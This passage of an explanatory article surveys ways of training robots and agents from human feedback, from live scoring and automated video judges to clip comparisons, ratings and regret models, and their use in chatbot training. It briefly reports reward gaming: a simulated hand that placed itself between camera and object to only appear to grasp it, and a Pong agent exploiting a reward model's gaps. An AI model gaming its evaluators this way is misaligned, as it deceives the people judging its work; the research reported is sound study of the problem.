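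The response may also have a cause other than the agent's mistake. Rare events produce a peak after about 300 milliseconds, which researchers associate with surprise and attention. This peak overlaps in time with the one after an error, so a surprisingly good move might look like a bad one. People also respond to their own mistakes. Someone steering an artificial arm while training it could produce an error signal because they gave the wrong command, and the arm's controller might then abandon a correct movement.

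Facial expressions and brain signals can replace button presses, but the trainer still has to watch and judge the agent's behavior, because they won't react to a mistake they haven't noticed. With an EEG, the trainer also has to wear electrodes.

### Letting a model watch the robot

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can score how well a video of a robot matches an instruction such as "pull the drawer out". It can do this for tasks that nobody has scored for it, whereas GUIDE's substitute for the trainer had to learn from the trainer's scores on the same task. If the model's scores are good enough, no one has to watch the robot learn.

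In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost when a model replaces a person as the judge. They trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three different judges: a person; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model made for robotics; and their own model, RoboReward, which had learned from about 45,000 scored examples. Most available robot videos show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or cutting it off early.

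| Judge | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap on the drawer task between RoboReward and the person is only two attempts. The poor result with Gemini on the first task is much less likely to be due to chance.

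These judges gave one score at the end of an attempt, which could last 70 steps, and the robot had to work out which of those steps had mattered. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a judge that estimates progress throughout the attempt, more like a trainer who responds as the robot moves. The judge learned from over a million recordings, partly by predicting which of two attempts was better.

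With Robometer scoring its attempts, a robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent in 45 minutes or less. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 percent. People only had to put the objects back between attempts. With a smaller version of RoboReward, the success rate reached 55 percent on the first task and did not improve on the second. This version of RoboReward often gave the highest score to mistakes such as picking up the wrong object.

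Other systems have the model compare two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring one. Models often give no preference when the two look alike, and each query costs money. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs that the model can probably tell apart. The method succeeded in 88.9 percent of attempts on average in benchmark tasks, 23.3 percentage points more than the alternatives tested, and a real robot learned three tasks with it. However, *DAPPER* (2025) found that models were often overconfident in their comparisons.

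### What the judges get wrong

The score a model gives a robot's behavior can depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave models the same robot videos with differently worded instructions. One model gave a video the lowest score for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and the highest for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

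One test measured how often a model gave the same video both a failing and a passing score when the instruction was reworded to describe the goal instead of the actions, or the reverse. This happened with 61 percent of videos for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30 percent for GPT-5.1, 16 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 percent for the smaller RoboReward model. Newer general models have since replaced the ones tested, but larger models in the test were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

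Judges can also miss setbacks, such as the robot dropping something. Many learn from successful recordings, in which more of the task is done as time passes, so they can treat elapsed time as progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,156 recordings for training and testing better judges, with 418 stretches of error marked to the exact frame. Labels like these take human work, but people do it before the robot starts learning.

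Judges are also less accurate on labs and robots that were not in their training. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge that classified attempts by a familiar type of robot with 95.2 percent accuracy, averaged over successes and failures. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, reached 93.3 percent on the same attempts with fewer images. On recordings from labs and robots that were not in its robot training, Chen's judge scored 78.2 percent, about the same as the model it was built on scored without that training (79.4 percent).

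### Checking the judge

A judge with this kind of accuracy can do a lot of harm early in training, when a robot rarely succeeds. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with human labels for 100 videos, half of them successes. GPT-5 recognised about 45 of the 50 failures and 33 of the 50 successes, which makes it look like a strict judge. But suppose it watches a beginner that succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts:

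- Of the 100 successes, it recognises 66.
- Of the 900 failures, it calls 90 successes.

Suppose an automated judge rewards 66% of a robot's successful attempts and 10% of its failed ones. If the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would reward 156 attempts, and more than half of them (90) would be failures. Once the robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 attempts, the same judge would reward 528 successes and only 20 failures. Human checks are therefore most valuable early in training.

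A person could review only the 156 rewarded attempts and remove the 90 false successes, which is much less work than watching all 1,000. The 34 successes that the judge missed would be harder to find because they are scattered among the 844 attempts it labeled as failures. A random sample of 50 of those would contain only about two.

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses the learning program to select which cases a person should check. A vision-language model compares pairs of short recordings and labels one in each pair as better, and a second model learns to predict reward from these labels. The program keeps a label if the two models agree and reverses it if they disagree strongly. A person labels only some of the cases in between, up to a fixed limit.

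On five simulated tasks, this worked as well with 1,000 human labels as an established method did with 2,000. The program could use up to 30,000 labels in all, so the vision-language model supplied most of them, but training on that model's labels alone failed. Ghosh and colleagues describe no human participants, so the saving is in the number of labels, not in measured time or effort. If both models make the same mistake, they agree, and the method doesn't show the case to a person.

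Asking people to check only a judge's low-confidence cases has a similar weakness. The probabilities from Chen's judge were off by about 3 percentage points on average with the familiar robot, but by about 15 in new labs, where the judge also made the most mistakes.

Automated judges therefore move human work from judging the robot to checking the judge. This work is easier to schedule because the person can review recordings hours later, pausing and replaying them, instead of responding within seconds. But the person has to start checking again when the robot moves to a new room or someone changes the camera or the instruction. As the judge improves, the person also has to look through more correct verdicts to find a wrong one.

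Recordings also don't always show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from other robot users, and in 65 of them that person could not clearly tell success from failure, though someone standing next to the robot might have been able to.

All these judges measure behaviour against a written instruction. This works for tasks such as opening a drawer, but not for preferences such as how much distance the robot should keep, because only the owner can confirm the judge's answer.

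## Comparing short clips instead

A person can also train an agent entirely from recordings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent kept practising in the meantime, and nobody had to watch it live.

The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They argued that using human feedback directly as the reward for such agents would take far too much human time, and that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

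### Turning choices into rewards

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from all the answers so far to predict a reward for every step. These predictions are the rewards that the agent tries to collect.

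The person never gives a number, so the reward model has to find rewards that explain the choices. If R1 is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1 and R2 the sum over clip 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

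Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.5 for clip 1 and 0.5 for clip 2. Then P = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 50, or about 71 percent.

The loss for each answer is -ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Leaving random answers aside, the loss in this example is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the network more. Training raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip relative to the other clip. After a tie, it brings the two clips' total predicted rewards closer together. It ignores pairs marked "can't tell".

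In the robot tasks, a single choice covers 15 to 60 steps and doesn't show which of them mattered. The network has to learn that from patterns across many comparisons, such as the robot being upright in most of the preferred clips. But the person's reaction time no longer causes errors, because each answer applies to the same two clips however long the person takes.

Comparisons also prevent the generosity that led to positive circuits in Knox and Stone's experiments. A person who likes both clips still has to choose one or call a tie. But comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, because adding the same amount to every step raises both sums equally and leaves P unchanged. In a task that can end, such a shift could make an agent linger or hurry to finish. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings from all their tasks because, if an attempt ended whenever the robot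 fell, the agent could learn something about the goal without human feedback. Removing the endings also keeps a shift in rewards from affecting when the agent finishes.

To decide which pairs to show, the program trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It then considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and picked those on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

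### What the agents learned

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right. Most of the people who compared clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a short guide for each task and instructions to choose the clip in which better things happened. For the hopping robot, the better clip was the one in which its centre moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker.

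With 700 comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on the task reward, although their learning was less stable. To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents using answers from a program that always chose the clip with more task reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. But on a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

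The seven Atari games were harder. The contractors played each game for five minutes and then answered 5,500 comparisons. The agents saw the screen with the score blacked out.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or nearly matched those that learned from the score |
| Seaquest | With the program's answers, the agent nearly caught up but learned more slowly |
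| Qbert | The same with the program's answers, but with human answers the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Agents improved a lot but did not catch up, even with the program's answers |
| Enduro | With human answers, the agent beat one that learned from the score using a similar algorithm |

In the racing game Enduro, a beginner rarely overtakes anyone by chance, so the score gives little guidance. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, training on human answers failed, possibly because short clips of the game can be confusing.

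Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between the results from human and programmed answers are unreliable. The broader finding, that a few hundred or a few thousand choices can replace a task reward, draws on fifteen tasks and doesn't depend on any one of them.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which one researcher made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience in that time because the simulation ran much faster than real life. Team members spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

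### Why a clip, and why a choice

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, with a program instead of people judging the comparisons. In the robot tasks, replacing clips with single moments made the agents learn much less from the same number of comparisons.

Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. When people judged very short clips, they spent much of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in line with the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range, to limit the time people spent getting their bearings and watching extra footage.

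The researchers also tested numerical scores, with the program reporting the exact total reward of each clip instead of choosing between clips. The reward model learned to predict that total. This worked much worse than choices in the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied widely in size. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

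Since the program's scores were perfect, this test shows how well a network learns from each kind of label, not how well people produce them. Christiano and colleagues used choices mainly because they thought people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, but they did not measure this.

### A worked comparison of the human time

The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and each experiment with human answers took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

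Deep TAMER's trainers watched Bowling at 20 steps per second. At that speed, watching 10 million steps would take about 139 hours. Answering 700 comparisons at 3 to 5 seconds each takes 35 to 58 minutes, so comparing clips would take between 1/240 and 1/140 of the time.

This comparison is only an illustration. Nobody has tested what an agent would learn if a person watched it for 139 hours, and the numbers come from different tasks. The most questionable assumption is that an agent with a live trainer would need just as many steps.

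In the Atari experiments, the agents trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at about 15 steps per second. The contractors spent about 5 hours comparing clips. They saw at most 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the total. The abstract of the conference version by Christiano and colleagues gives the share as about 0.1 percent, and the abstract of another version gives it as less than 1 percent.

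The researchers priced the 5 hours at $36, using the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari agent at about $25. At the same wage, 900 hours of watching would have cost about $6,500. Once labour costs little more than computing, reducing it further gains little, and they wrote that they were already close to that point.

### Where the saving comes from

Much of the difference in human attention arises because people who compare clips see only a sample of the agent's behaviour. A TAMER trainer has to watch even the steps that need no response.

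The reward model learns from these answers and can then score millions of steps that nobody has seen. Without it, only half a percent of the behaviour would have feedback.

Because people judge clips rather than the live agent, the agent can also practise faster than anyone could watch. The Atari agents learned from 16 copies of the game at once. The contractors signed up for sessions on a spreadsheet and could be ten minutes late without harm.

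People could not make all the comparisons in advance, though. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start, the reward model was trained only on a beginner's behavior, and the agents learned to exploit its gaps. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. People therefore have to keep comparing clips throughout training, which took about a day for an Atari game. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the usual schedule.

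All of these savings would remain if a person watched one recorded clip at a time and approved or disapproved of it, and the reward model could learn from those judgments too. The need to save human attention is a strong argument for judging samples of recorded behaviour, but whether people should compare the clips or rate them is a separate question.

### TAMER also learns a model

Christiano and colleagues aimed their objection mainly at two earlier methods, COACH and the one Pilarski and colleagues used for the prosthetic arm. With both, the agent learns only while a person is giving feedback. If a game takes thousands of hours to learn, the person has to be there that whole time.

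This objection is fair for long tasks but weak for short ones, such as the five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot learned in less than two minutes each.

It applies less well to TAMER, whose model of human reward keeps working after the trainer leaves. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that TAMER also learns a reward function, and objected only that Knox and Stone had tested it on much simpler tasks. GUIDE later went further, with a substitute for the trainer.

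A TAMER agent relies on its trainer to consider where each action will lead. Christiano and colleagues instead told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, and used reinforcement learning to work out how to reach the situations they preferred. In the corridor, a TAMER trainer has to approve of each move towards the dock. Someone comparing clips could prefer the one in which the robot is docked, and the robot would have to discover the way there by itself.

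Comparing clips therefore moves the work of looking ahead from the person to the agent. This makes the person's task easier, but it is also a major reason the agent needs so much practice.

### Deep TAMER's reply

Warnell and colleagues replied that the comparison method needs a simulator running in the background while people answer, and a robot in the real world may not have one. The method also needs about 10 million steps during that time, which takes powerful hardware. They wrote that Deep TAMER learns from a few thousand steps on an ordinary laptop.

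The Deep TAMER paper's "a few thousand" slightly understates the number of steps its method needed. A 15-minute session at 20 steps per second contains 18,000 steps, and the average agent had taken about 8,400 when it overtook its trainers. Deep TAMER also used a simulator beforehand to pretrain its encoder. Even so, 10 million steps is more than 500 times as many as 18,000.

In the 35 to 58 minutes that 700 comparisons take, a live trainer can watch 42,000 to 70,000 steps at the Bowling speed. If the agent can learn the task in fewer steps than that, live feedback takes less of the person's time. Deep TAMER's trainers needed 15 minutes, plus ten minutes of practice. If the agent needs millions of steps even with good feedback, comparing clips takes far less of the person's time.

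It isn't known how many tasks fall on each side of that line. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which was not among the seven Atari games in the 2017 comparison study. Deep TAMER may have needed so few steps because Bowling depends on very few decisions. A trainer probably couldn't teach a simulated robot with many joints to do a backflip by approving individual joint movements, since few people could say which movements are right.

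For a physical robot, comparing clips saves the person's time but not the robot's. The backflip took 70 hours of experience to learn, which would keep a physical robot running for almost three days without a break, and someone would have to pick it up whenever it fell. Ten million steps at 20 per second would take 139 hours. Live approval is therefore most attractive when the robot's time is scarce, and comparing clips is most attractive when a fast simulator is available.

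Recordings can also mislead. OpenAI's team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A trainer who could walk around a real robot would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

### The effort behind each answer

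Counting hours treats a minute of comparing clips as equal to a minute of live watching, but researchers have made opposite predictions about which is harder. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) expected that judging longer stretches of behaviour would be much less demanding than judging single actions, because people can see how things turn out. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues warned that watching two clips might take more time or mental effort per answer. They also noted that the best clip length is hard to choose, and suggested letting people adjust it as they go.

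Some evidence suggests that comparing is light work. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparisons about a robot's behaviour rated their overall workload at 17.4 on the NASA questionnaire, lower than people in another study who had taught a robot by moving it with their hands. Most of the clearly reported gap was in physical demand, which the comparison group rated at 3.8 and the other group at 31.7. There was no sign that comparing took more mental effort. But the two groups came from separate studies, and neither gave live approval, so the result doesn't show whether a TAMER trainer works harder.

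Showing more than two clips at once might make better use of each minute of a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tool for comparing whole groups of behaviours. Ten experts used it for 21 minutes and an ordinary two-clip tool for another 21. In seven of the ten sessions, the group tool produced the better policy. That could easily be chance, but the experiment held human time fixed, which is the right way to test such a claim and is rarely done.

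### From clips to chatbots

The 2017 method became far more important for language models than for robots. It grew into the technique described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which lists TAMER among the first papers with a similar approach and the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference. Researchers at OpenAI soon replaced the clips with text. People read two summaries of the same article and chose the better one, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then for ChatGPT.

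Comparisons suit text particularly well. A finished answer stays on the screen, so the reader can take as long as they like, and a language model can write thousands of answers without a robot or a simulator. Live approval would mean judging each word as it appeared, which has no obvious advantage over waiting for the whole answer. The success of comparisons in training chatbots is therefore weak evidence about how people should train a robot that is moving in front of them.

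By 2026, comparisons were one of several sources of reward for language models. In mathematics and programming, developers often reward answers that a program can verify, for example by checking them against a known solution. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check. It describes reward models trained on comparisons as working almost anywhere, but needing people's preferences and sometimes being hard to interpret.

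For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model judges an answer on each criterion, and a program combines the results into one reward. The reward therefore depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as it does with the automated judges of robot videos.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and comparisons the two dominant forms of supervision for these tasks. It lists two standard tools for learning from comparisons: reinforcement learning with a reward model, and direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. It cites a study in which rubrics worked better than reward models trained on comparisons for teaching models to follow instructions. Rubrics and comparisons overlap, since some researchers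 use rubrics to generate comparisons without asking people.

Developers have also looked for ways to rely on fewer human answers. According to Kili Technology, a company that sells data labelling, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 model on hard-to-verify tasks with a reward model that writes out its judgements rather than returning only a number, which reduced the need for large-scale human labelling. But Anthropic still pays workers to choose between outputs, among other tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July.

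Comparisons have not become the default in the same way for robots that work alongside people. In the 20 studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, comparisons were no more common than ratings. The reviewers noted one drawback that ratings avoid: someone or something must first select suitable pairs.

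## Whether comparisons are better data than scores

Judging recorded clips saves time whether people score or compare them. So the case for comparisons depends partly on whether a choice between two clips gives the agent better information than a score for each.

### When a trainer's scale drifts

A score is only useful if it means the same thing throughout training, but trainers often become stricter as an agent improves.

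The largest body of evidence on such drift comes from chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters could pick the better answer, call a tie or call both bad. The researchers used only votes on models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs often judged in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. But relative judgements held steady. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

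The same voters also became harsher on the same pairs of models, by about 2.3 percentage points a month, so new visitors don't explain the change. The voters may have come to expect more as newer models improved. Their questions may also have become harder in ways that the researchers could not check, since the records did not include the text. These votes span months, so they don't show how much a robot trainer's standards move in ten minutes.

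Suppose a trainer scores an agent in a maze from -1 to 1, always giving 0.2 more for heading towards a visible treasure than for exploring. Between minute 2 and minute 9, the trainer's standards drift upwards and every score drops by 0.8. Meanwhile, the agent improves, so it explores less often.

| | Exploring | Heading for the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | 8 scores of 0.6 | 2 scores of 0.8 |
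| Minute 9 | 2 scores of -0.2 | 8 scores of 0 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.16 |

A model fitted to these scores would predict the average for each behaviour, so it would rank exploring above heading for the treasure, the reverse of the trainer's preference. Comparing behaviours within the same minute avoids this mistake. Each minute contains 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of one behaviour with the other, and heading for the treasure has the higher score in all 32 pairs across the two minutes.

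This works only if both behaviours occur close together. If the agent had only explored in minute 2 and only headed for the treasure in minute 9, comparisons within a minute would not show which behaviour was better.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen built Pref-GUIDE to deal with this kind of drift. In the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers, they found moments that looked nearly identical but had received very different scores at different times. They concluded that trainers first reward an agent for trying things and later expect it to pursue the goal. Lapses of attention could produce the same pattern, and so could context missing from the recordings, each of which contains only three images. The pattern was also less obvious in Bowling than in the two mazes.

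GUIDE's original substitute for the trainer learned to predict the scores themselves. The individual version of Pref-GUIDE learns from comparisons that a program derives from those scores:

1. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and pairs each with every other. This gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
2. In each pair, it marks the behaviour with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 percent of the total range, it records a tie.
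3. It trains a reward model for that trainer on these labels, using the standard formula for clip comparisons.

The tie threshold is 0.1 on a scale from -1 to 1, so scores of 0.50 and 0.55 count as a tie, while 0.50 beats 0.20. Without the threshold, the model would also learn from tiny mouse movements that the trainer may not have intended.

The forty-five comparisons the program derives from ten scores add no information, and they omit the size of each difference. Any improvement must therefore come from discarding something misleading in the scores.

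In the tests, agents trained with a person for five minutes in Bowling or ten in a maze, then continued for 15 or 50 minutes with one of the substitutes in the person's place. With feedback from the 15 trainers who did best on GUIDE's cognitive tests, the individual version clearly beat the model fitted to scores in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it fell slightly below the score model in Find Treasure. Comparing nearby scores can remove a slow drift, but it can't correct for a trainer who misjudges the agent or isn't paying attention.

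Removing the tie threshold made the agents noticeably worse. Taking pairs from the whole session instead of five-second windows also made them noticeably worse, which supports the idea that drift was part of the problem.

### Letting 50 people vote

Some raters are also stricter than others. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of an AI program that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the average scores levelled off, but adjusting for the change of reviewers showed that the program was still improving.

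The voting version of Pref-GUIDE trains a separate model for each of the 50 trainers and has all 50 models judge every pair of behaviours. It averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1, so a narrow majority counts for less than a near-unanimous one. A final reward model then learns from these labels. A trainer who scores everything low doesn't skew the labels, because each model only picks the better behaviour in a pair.

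This version did best in all three tasks, whether the agents had started with the top 15 trainers or with any of the 50. In both mazes it also beat a reward that experts had written by hand. A single model trained on everyone's pooled data did worse in the mazes, probably because different trainers had scored similar behaviour in conflicting ways.

The voting version also used far more human time. For each maze, it drew on 500 minutes of watching, ten from each of 50 people, while each score model used ten minutes from one person. To separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of using more people, researchers would need to average 50 score models as well. Voting also assumes that everyone wants roughly the same thing. That is true of finding treasure, but people can reasonably disagree about how close a robot should stand.

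Neither version reduced the time trainers initially spent watching, because Ji and Chen used feedback recorded live while each trainer watched an agent for the full session. Their method can save time only afterwards, if it produces a better substitute for the trainer, who then doesn't have to come back.

Nobody in this experiment chose between two clips, either. The experiment is therefore a clean test of two ways to learn from the same scores, but it can't show whether people give better answers when asked to compare.

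### Asking people to do both

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested scores against comparisons in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with 20 people who had no experience of the tasks. Each person trained two simulated robots for 30 minutes each, one by rating single clips as good or bad and the other by choosing between two clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the order of the two sessions was random.

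| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per answer | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Clips shown per minute | 14.0 | 17.4 |

People saw more clips when comparing them than when scoring them, but gave fewer answers. They also found comparing more demanding and discouraging, though they were evenly split on which method they preferred.

The agents trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better, on the two tasks that had a score. Both methods worked on the third task, a backflip. Only six or seven people took part in each task, and the results varied a lot. One of the rating-trained agents did very badly. This is reasonable evidence that ratings can match comparisons for the same human time, but weak evidence that they are better.

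The difference in speed also depends on the clips. In one task, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings because the two clips often looked almost the same. The contractors in the 2017 experiments compared clips about as quickly as people rated them here.

White and colleagues' method partly corrects for strict or generous raters. Its reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, and the program then sets a boundary between "bad" and "good" to match the person's ratings. If the person has called 60 percent of the clips bad, 60 percent of the predictions fall below the boundary. A consistently strict rater therefore does little harm. But the same boundary applies to early and late ratings, so a change in standards during the session still causes errors. White and colleagues listed this kind of inconsistency as an unsolved problem and suggested that fatigue might contribute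 to it.

Comparing takes much longer when the recordings show a whole task. In *FARPLS* (2024), people compared 115 pairs of recordings of a robot picking up and placing objects. The sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes, including instructions and a survey, so each pair took at most about a minute on average.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a project to personalise robots for people with paralysis, tested a comparison method that called for 153 answers, one for each possible pair of 18 options. Participants completed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed and suffered severe fatigue. Rating each option once would take only 18 answers. The test put comparisons at a disadvantage, though, because a program that picks informative pairs doesn't need to show all of them.

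### Comparing whole groups

Another way to reduce the work is to get more than one comparison from each answer. The tool in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* arranges recordings in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups, such as five clips of a robot falling over and three clips of it hopping, and says which group is better.

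The program turns that answer into pairs for the reward model. It makes only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, so this example gives five of the 15 possible pairs, and every clip appears in at least one. When the researchers used all possible pairs instead, the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

In the evaluation by ten experts, the tool elicited 86.7 percent more preferences than ordinary pairwise comparison in the same time. This figure counts pairs that the program generated, so it overstates how many separate judgements people made. By the task's own score, 10.8 percent of the tool's preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent for ordinary comparison. The resulting agents earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for ordinary comparison, but with so few experts the difference was not statistically significant.

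The extra preferences also took more effort. The experts rated the group tool harder to use, and one of the most successful found the ordinary tool "less cognitively demanding". The experts had all worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year and had half an hour of training on the two tools.

A simulation suggests that the choice of groups matters more than the number of preferences. With the same number of preferences, groups that the program selected led to worse agents than ordinary pairs did. The best results came from a simulated user who chose groups covering the whole range from poor to good behaviour, though the lead over ordinary pairs could have been due to chance.

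### What a single choice leaves out

A choice between two clips contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. It doesn't show how much better one clip is or whether either is good. If a robot falls over in both clips, the person can only say which fall was better.

Ratings can contain more information if they have more than two categories. A member of White and colleagues' team tried two to eight categories on a simulated robot, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. Having too many categories makes it hard to remember what each one means.

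Comparisons can also record how strongly one clip is preferred over another. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual choice of left, right or equal with a number from 0 to 1, and their simulated robots earned more reward. But a program generated these numbers from the task reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge degrees of preference reliably. The program also based the strength of each preference only on how good the better clip was, so it recorded a strong preference even when one excellent clip barely beat another.

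Researchers may be able to keep absolute judgements and correct them for drift. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Correcting for this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A robot trainer could rate the same few clips at the beginning, middle and end of a long session. Any change in those ratings would show how far the trainer's scale had moved, and the trainer would need to give only a few extra answers.

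### Judging decisions instead of rewards

A short clip may end before the consequences of an action appear. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The standard formula adds up the rewards within each clip, so it favours the first, which contains no damage. Most people would probably choose the second because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

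Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare clips by their regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) - (rewards in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that point on.

Suppose the robot in the corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the dock on tile 5. On tile 3 it is two steps from the dock, so V(start) = -2. Two clips begin there:

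- The robot rolls forward to tile 4 and then to the dock. It loses 2 points and has nothing left to lose, so its regret is -2 - (-2 + 0) = 0.
- The robot rolls back to tile 2 and then to tile 1. It also loses 2 points, but it is now four steps from the dock, so its regret is -2 - (-2 - 4) = 4.

Both clips have a total reward of -2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If the formula uses negative regret instead, it predicts that 98 percent of choices will favour the robot that docked.

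Regret can also separate good decisions from good luck, if the formula allows for chance. A clip of someone winning the lottery contains a large reward, but this version of regret would correctly count buying the ticket as a bad bet.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea with 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short trips by a delivery van in a simple game. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing, so the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 percent to the choice a person made, and the total-reward model about 54 percent. The regret model fit people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

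When data were scarce, the regret model learned a reward that led to nearly perfect driving more often than the total-reward model did. With larger sets of choices, both models succeeded.

These results weaken the argument that comparing clips spares people the work of looking ahead. People seem to look ahead anyway.

Researchers have also tried to make people's answers fit the standard formula instead. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of the question for small groups of nine people. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made people slightly more likely to choose the one with the higher total reward. Asking which showed "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already judged the paths that way.

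Teaching people to calculate total reward or regret affected their choices more when they stayed in the same game. In a new game, only the lessons about total reward still had a clear effect. The researchers suspected that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game had tired people out. Even so, the regret model fitted the choices of people without this training better than the total-reward model fitted the choices of people trained in total reward.

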